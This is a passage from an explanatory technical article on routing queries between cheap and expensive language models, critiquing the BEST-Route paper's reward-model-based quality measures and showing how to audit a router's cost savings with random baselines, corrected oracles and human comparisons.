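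*ReCal* computes correctness rewards by comparing answers with known ones. When a reward model supplies the scores instead, a wide spread of scores for a query may reflect real differences or large scoring errors, so giving such queries more weight could make the router worse.

### Setting the price

The price difference between the models determines how useful a router's predictions are. In the invented example, the large model's true lead averages 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and its extra cost counts as 0.5 points. The small model is therefore the better choice on the 31% of queries where the lead is below 0.5 points. The number of these queries a router finds depends on how much of the variation in the lead it can predict.

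| Share of variance predicted | Queries sent to the small model | Gain per query over always using the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 18% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 31% | 0.20 |

The gain includes both quality and cost. Because its evidence is weak, a weak predictor reasonably keeps its estimates close to the average lead of 1 point, so it rarely finds a query on which the small model is good enough.

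A modest bias in the reward model can cancel the benefit of routing. If it favours the small model by 0.5 points on every query, the router that predicts 30% of the variance sends half of the queries to the small model instead of 18%, and its gain of 0.05 points over always using the large model becomes a loss of 0.03. If the reward model instead makes every score gap 1.5 times too wide, the small model gets only 11% of the queries. A price that suits one reward model can therefore be wrong for another, and anyone who changes the reward model should reset the price.

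The cost figures also need checking, because Hasanaliyev and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to a model's number of parameters, and providers' prices don't always follow size. In the price list that Xue and colleagues used, a 14B Qwen3 model costs $0.35 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), while a 32B one costs $0.16.

Which model is cheaper can also change from one message to the next in a long conversation. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, and Xue and colleagues assume a discount of 80%. Suppose a conversation is 10,000 tokens long, the next answer will take 500, and the 80B model in their list has already processed the whole conversation. At their prices, an answer from the 80B model costs about $0.0009. An answer from the 8B model costs about $0.0022, because that model has to process the conversation from the start.

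## Auditing the savings a router reports

A router usually comes with a claim such as "60% cheaper with less than 1% loss of quality". Anyone can check the saving against a bill, but the loss is harder to check because it depends on the scorer used to measure it, which is often the same one used to train the router. BEST-Route, developed largely at Microsoft, is a good worked example because its paper describes each stage in detail.

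### How BEST-Route chooses

*BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) combines routing with best-of-n selection. Its large model, GPT-4o, always answers once. In the main results, seven cheaper models can each answer up to five times, and a small reward model called the selector picks the answer to return.

Before any model answers, the router predicts a match probability for each combination of a cheap model and the number of answers it would generate. This is the chance that the answer selected from them will score at least as high as a single answer from GPT-4o. The router has only 44 million parameters. It reads the query once, then uses a separate output layer to compute the probability for each combination.

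The user sets a threshold, and the router drops every option whose match probability falls below it. It estimates the cost of each remaining option as

$$n\,\bar{\ell}_M\,p^{\text{out}}_M + \ell_q\,p^{\text{in}}_M,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $\bar{\ell}_M$ is the average length of model $M$'s answers in the training data, $\ell_q$ is the length of the query, and the two $p$'s are the model's prices per output and input token. The router picks the cheapest option, or GPT-4o if no option reaches the threshold. The formula counts the query's length once for all $n$ answers, which is right only if the provider charges that way.

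The example below uses the paper's prices for a query of 100 tokens and answers of 300. The match probabilities are invented.

| Option | Match probability | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 0.35 | $0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best of five | 0.62 | $0.95 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, one answer | 0.55 | $2.10 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | – | $5.00 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the router samples five answers from Llama, at about a fifth of GPT-4o's cost. With a threshold of 0.7, it uses GPT-4o. A model as good as GPT-4o that answers once has a match probability of about 0.5, not 1, because even a second answer from GPT-4o would outscore the first only about half the time.

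### One reward model in three roles

Ding and colleagues measure quality with armoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained from Llama 3. They use it at three points:

- To train the selector, they had each language model answer every query 20 times and scored the answers with armoRM. They took the best, median and worst of each 20 and taught the selector to rank the best above the median and the median above the worst.
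- To train the router, they labelled each combination with the probability that its selected answer gets an armoRM score at least as high as GPT-4o's.
- To test the whole system, they compared its average armoRM score on 1,000 new queries with the score from always using GPT-4o.

Suppose armoRM overrates answers with bullet points. The selector then learns to pick bulleted answers, the labels record them as matches for GPT-4o, and the test shows almost no loss of quality. New test queries can't expose the error, because armoRM scores the answers to those too.

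The paper reports that the selected answer's armoRM score keeps rising as $n$ grows, and takes this as a sign that the selector isn't exploiting errors in its scores. The result does show that the selector imitates armoRM well, but a selector that had also learned armoRM's mistakes would produce the same curve.

The earlier best-of-n example suggests how large the effect could be, even with a scorer that favours neither model. With five samples, the small model's selected answer outscores the large model's single answer about 53% of the time but is better only about 30% of the time. A router trained on those scores, with a threshold of 0.5, would choose the small model. The inflation in BEST-Route is probably smaller, because the selector is an imperfect copy of armoRM and makes some errors that armoRM doesn't.

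### What the percentages measure

Ding and colleagues also tested the router with BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. All the drops below are relative to always using GPT-4o.

| Cost saving | Drop in armoRM score | Drop in BLEU | Drop in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 0.47% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
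| 60% | 0.80% | 18.1% | 22.0% |

The 0.8% is a fall in the average score, which very different sets of answers could produce. Like the other percentages, it isn't the share of answers that got worse. armoRM's scores run from −1 to 1, and the paper's two example answers score 0.112 and 0.127. Suppose GPT-4o averages 0.127, so that 0.8% is about 0.001 points, and every difference between two answers is 0.015 points, as in the example. The router could then have given 7% of users a worse answer and nobody a better one, or 30% a worse answer and 23% a better one.

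The percentage also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding 1 to every armoRM score would leave every comparison unchanged but shrink the percentage drop from 0.8% to 0.09%.

An 18% drop in BLEU means 18% less overlap with the reference text. The score can fall when a correct answer uses different words, and stay high when a wrong answer repeats the reference's phrases. Ding and colleagues say that such measures often agree poorly with human judgement. The BLEU and ROUGE results therefore neither show that a fifth of the answers got worse nor confirm the 0.8%.

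They are more useful for comparing routers, because armoRM isn't used in the scoring. N-label routing, the paper's strongest baseline, predicts which models can handle a query and picks the cheapest of them. At a 60% saving, it loses 32% on BLEU and 28% on ROUGE, so BEST-Route's advantage over it doesn't depend on armoRM alone.

### The evidence for armoRM

The paper says that its Appendix C independently demonstrates the effectiveness of armoRM's scores. The appendix explains that armoRM combines 19 aspects of quality, such as correctness and coherence, then compares two answers to a question about whether fever is normal during an illness. Both answers say that fever is a natural defence. The one scoring 0.127 also advises seeing a doctor if a temperature above 38.3°C lasts more than a couple of days, while the one scoring 0.112 doesn't.

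This example shows that a small difference in score can reflect a difference that matters to a user. Most people would probably prefer the answer that armoRM scored higher. But the example is one hand-picked pair with no human ratings, and the better answer is also nearly twice as long, so a scorer that favoured length would have scored it higher too.

Better evidence comes from tests outside the paper, in which Gera and colleagues found that armoRM ranked whole models much as Chatbot Arena's users did. The router's labels require armoRM to judge whether one Llama answer matches one GPT-4o answer in quality, and those tests don't establish that it can. *RewardBench 2* also found that reward models trained from Llama favour Llama's answers, and Llama 3.1 8B is one of the cheap models here.

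### Adding a specialised coding model

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues tested coding queries with and without Codestral-22B, a model built for code. The other options were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B.

| Cost saving | Drop without Codestral | Drop with Codestral | Improvement from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50% | −0.10% | 0.60 points |
| 20% | 0.77% | −0.50% | 1.27 points |
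| 40% | 2.67% | 2.49% | 0.18 points |
| 60% | 5.64% | 5.11% | 0.53 points |

The negative drop means that the router with Codestral scored slightly higher than GPT-4o alone at a 20% saving. Many queries moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to Codestral, which plausibly has a real advantage as a specialist. Best-of-n selection alone can't easily explain the result, because the router without Codestral could also sample several answers and its quality still dropped by 0.77%. But armoRM again scored the answers, and running the programs would be a much stronger test for code.

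### Routing at random for the same cost

A router can save money just by using a cheap model often. To show that its choices help, we need to compare it with a system that uses each model as often as the router does but ignores the query. Hasanaliyev and colleagues made this comparison with their shuffled baseline, which costs the same as the router if cost depends only on the model.

BEST-Route doesn't report a shuffle baseline, which would assign queries to models at random, but its published figures allow a rough estimate of one. Always taking the best of five answers from Llama 3.1 8B lowers the armoRM score by 1.1% compared with always using GPT-4o. If answers from the two models are equally long, five Llama answers cost about 20% as much as one from GPT-4o. Sending a random 75% of queries to Llama and the rest to GPT-4o would then cut the cost by 60% and the score by $0.75 \times 1.1\%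 = 0.83\%$.

| Cost saving | BEST-Route's drop | Random mix, estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.28% |
| 40% | 0.47% | 0.55% |
| 60% | 0.80% | 0.83% |

By this estimate, nearly all of the saving comes from sampling a cheap model five times, and choosing the right queries adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate depends on answer length. If Llama's answers were 50% longer than GPT-4o's, the random mix would lose 0.95% at a 60% saving, and the router would look somewhat better. Still, the paper doesn't show how much the routing itself contributes.

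Other routers have also compared poorly with simple baselines. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### Why the oracle router looks too good

Researchers often compare the best single model with an oracle router to estimate how much a router could gain. If the oracle uses the same answers to choose a model and to score it, luck inflates the oracle's score.

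Suppose five models are equally good on a query, and each model's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $G$ answers then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{G}$. The highest of five independent averages lies above the true value by

$$1.163\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

The overestimate is $1.16\sigma$ with one answer from each model and $0.21\sigma$ with 32, the number Hasanaliyev and colleagues used for their five models. The table also gives the overestimate in points for a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the sourdough example.

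| Answers per model | Overestimate | With $\sigma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16σ | 0.70 points |
| 4 | 0.58σ | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 0.37σ | 0.22 points |
| 32 | 0.21σ | 0.12 points |
| 100 | 0.12σ | 0.07 points |

The models are equally good, so no router can gain anything, yet the oracle appears to gain 0.12 points per query even with 32 answers per model. Testing more queries doesn't reduce this overestimate, since it occurs on each one. It is smaller when one model is clearly better, because luck then rarely changes which model the oracle picks.

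An inflated oracle also makes real routers look worse than they are. If the true gain available is 0.10 points and luck adds another 0.10 to the oracle's estimated gain, a perfect router appears to capture only half of the possible gain. Comparisons between routers are safer. Hasanaliyev and colleagues report regret, the oracle's expected reward minus the router's, and use the same oracle value for every router, so an error in that value doesn't change the differences between routers.

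The usual fix is to split the answers, for example by using 16 to choose each query's model and the other 16 to score it. The apparent gain then averages zero when all five models are equally good. If the models differ, the estimate is slightly low because the choice based on 16 answers is sometimes wrong. Splitting doesn't remove scorer bias, which affects both halves in the same way.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested an oracle that chooses how many answers a small model should sample before taking a majority vote on a science question. When the same answers were used to choose and to score, the oracle gained 14 points over a single answer for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. Using different answers for the two steps lowered the score of an oracle limited to 32 samples by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. After a further check, the paper estimates realistic gains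 of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

### Benchmarks that correct the oracle

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, collected ten answers per prompt from 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They measured how the oracle's score changes with the number of answers and extrapolated the curve to an unlimited number. Extrapolating from only ten answers is risky, because in their simulations the overestimate didn't shrink at a steady rate until there were about 50 answers.

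On average, the best single model scores 82.4%, the uncorrected oracle 89.4% and the corrected oracle 88.8%, so luck accounts for about a tenth of the apparent gain. Luck accounts for more on some benchmarks, such as BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The best single model scores 35.8% there, and correction reduces the oracle's gain over it from 17.8 points to 13.3.

Cost estimates have a similar problem, because an oracle that also selects for low cost favours models whose sampled answers happened to be short. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, the oracle's estimated cost was about 35% below the corrected figure. Most of the costs in the paper's table are too low, which makes the savings look too large, although the text describes the cost error as an overestimate.

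Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells model routing. Their headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, requires ten answers from every model and a free, perfect judge to pick a correct one. By the paper's figures, these answers cost about 55 times as much as one from the best single model. GPQA's questions have four options, so even 21 random guesses, one for each model, would include the correct option 99.8% of the time.

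Suppose two models are each right half the time on a query, independently of each other. An oracle that counts the query as solved when either model is right scores 75%, but a router that chooses one model before seeing any answer can score at most 50%. Chen (2026) measured this difference in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models and assuming that the models' successes are independent.

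| Test | Best choice of one model | Extra credit for any correct answer | Questions with extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.98% | 0.37 points | 13 of 500 |
| MATH-500 | 87.71% | 3.54 points | 113 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 82.69% | 5.10 points | 73 of 198 |

The extra credit depends heavily on the models in the pool. On GPQA-Diamond it is 0.55 points with only the Qwen2.5 models and 7.73 points without them. In a follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) used three newer models on MATH-500 and found a difference far below 3.5 points. The models, pool size and sampling settings all changed together, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Chen recommends reporting all of these, plus the number of answers per question and the maximum answer length, alongside any gap between a router and an oracle.

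Luck and extra credit probably don't explain the whole gap, since using repeated answers barely lowered the score of a perfect router in the *Routing Plateau* comparison. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need more information than the query, such as the start of a model's answer, because attempting a task can reveal difficulties that aren't clear from the query.

### How to audit a router

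An audit should test the finished system on queries like those it will receive, with the threshold fixed in advance. Trying ten thresholds on the test queries and reporting the best one brings back the winner's curse. Four parts matter most:

1. Use a scorer that played no part in training. For BEST-Route, that excludes armoRM and the selector, and preferably other reward models trained from Llama. Unit tests or known answers are better where they exist.
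2. Generate fresh answers. If the system samples five answers and returns one, the audit should do the same and score only the answer that a user would see. An oracle needs separate answers for choosing and scoring.
3. Compare the router with random routing at the same cost. Shuffle its choices among the queries, including the number of answers, and then check the bill, since a shuffle may send longer queries to the expensive model.
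4. Have people compare answers on a random sample of the queries that the router sent to the small model. They should see the returned answer beside a fresh answer from the large model, in random order and without names.

If the aim is to count worse answers, the human comparison can leave out queries that the router sent to the large model, because those users got the large model's answer. Finding missed savings would require checking some of those queries too.

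It also helps to include pairs in which the large model wrote both answers. Raters will judge some of its answers worse than others, and auditors shouldn't count that variation as a loss from routing.

The reported saving should also be checked against actual bills, because BEST-Route estimates cost from average answer lengths. For GPT-4o, the average error is $0.0027 per query, the price of about 180 output tokens. Drawing 20 answers instead of one also made Llama 3.1 8B about 59% slower in the paper's tests, and the router and selector together added 0.62 seconds.

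### An invented audit

Suppose a router sends 60% of queries to a small model, and each of these costs a tenth as much as a large-model answer. The service saves 54% of its bill. According to the reward model's labels, 90% of the small model's answers match the large model's, so the share of all users who get a worse answer is

$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.90) = 6\%.$$

We pick 200 of the small model's queries at random and ask people to compare fresh answers. They judge that the small model's answer is at least as good on 140, or 70%, with a margin of 6 points either way. The estimate becomes

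$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.70) = 18\%,$$

with a range of about 14% to 22%. Three times as many users get a worse answer as the labels implied. Raters also judge one large-model answer worse than another in 5% of the control pairs, so ordinary variation could account for about 3 of the 18 points.

Next, we shuffle the router's choices and have people check 200 of the queries that now go to the small model. The small model's answers match the large model's on 75% of these queries according to the labels, and on 66% according to people. By the labels, the router's choices prevent a worse answer for 9% of all users. By the human ratings, they do so for only about 2%, and that could be chance, since the gap between 70% with the router's choices and 66% with the shuffled ones has a margin of error of 9 points. Measuring this gap to within 4 points would take about 1,000 checked queries in each group.

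We can also use the ratings to reset the threshold. We divide the router's 200 checked queries into halves by predicted match probability. People find that 80% of the answers match in the upper half and 60% in the lower half. If the router sends only the upper half to the small model, that model gets 30% of all queries, and $0.30 \times 0.20 = 6\%$ of users get a worse answer. This is the loss originally estimated from the labels, but the saving falls from 54% of the bill to 27%. The new threshold needs its own check on fresh queries, because the 80% is based on 100 ratings and has a margin of error of 8 points.
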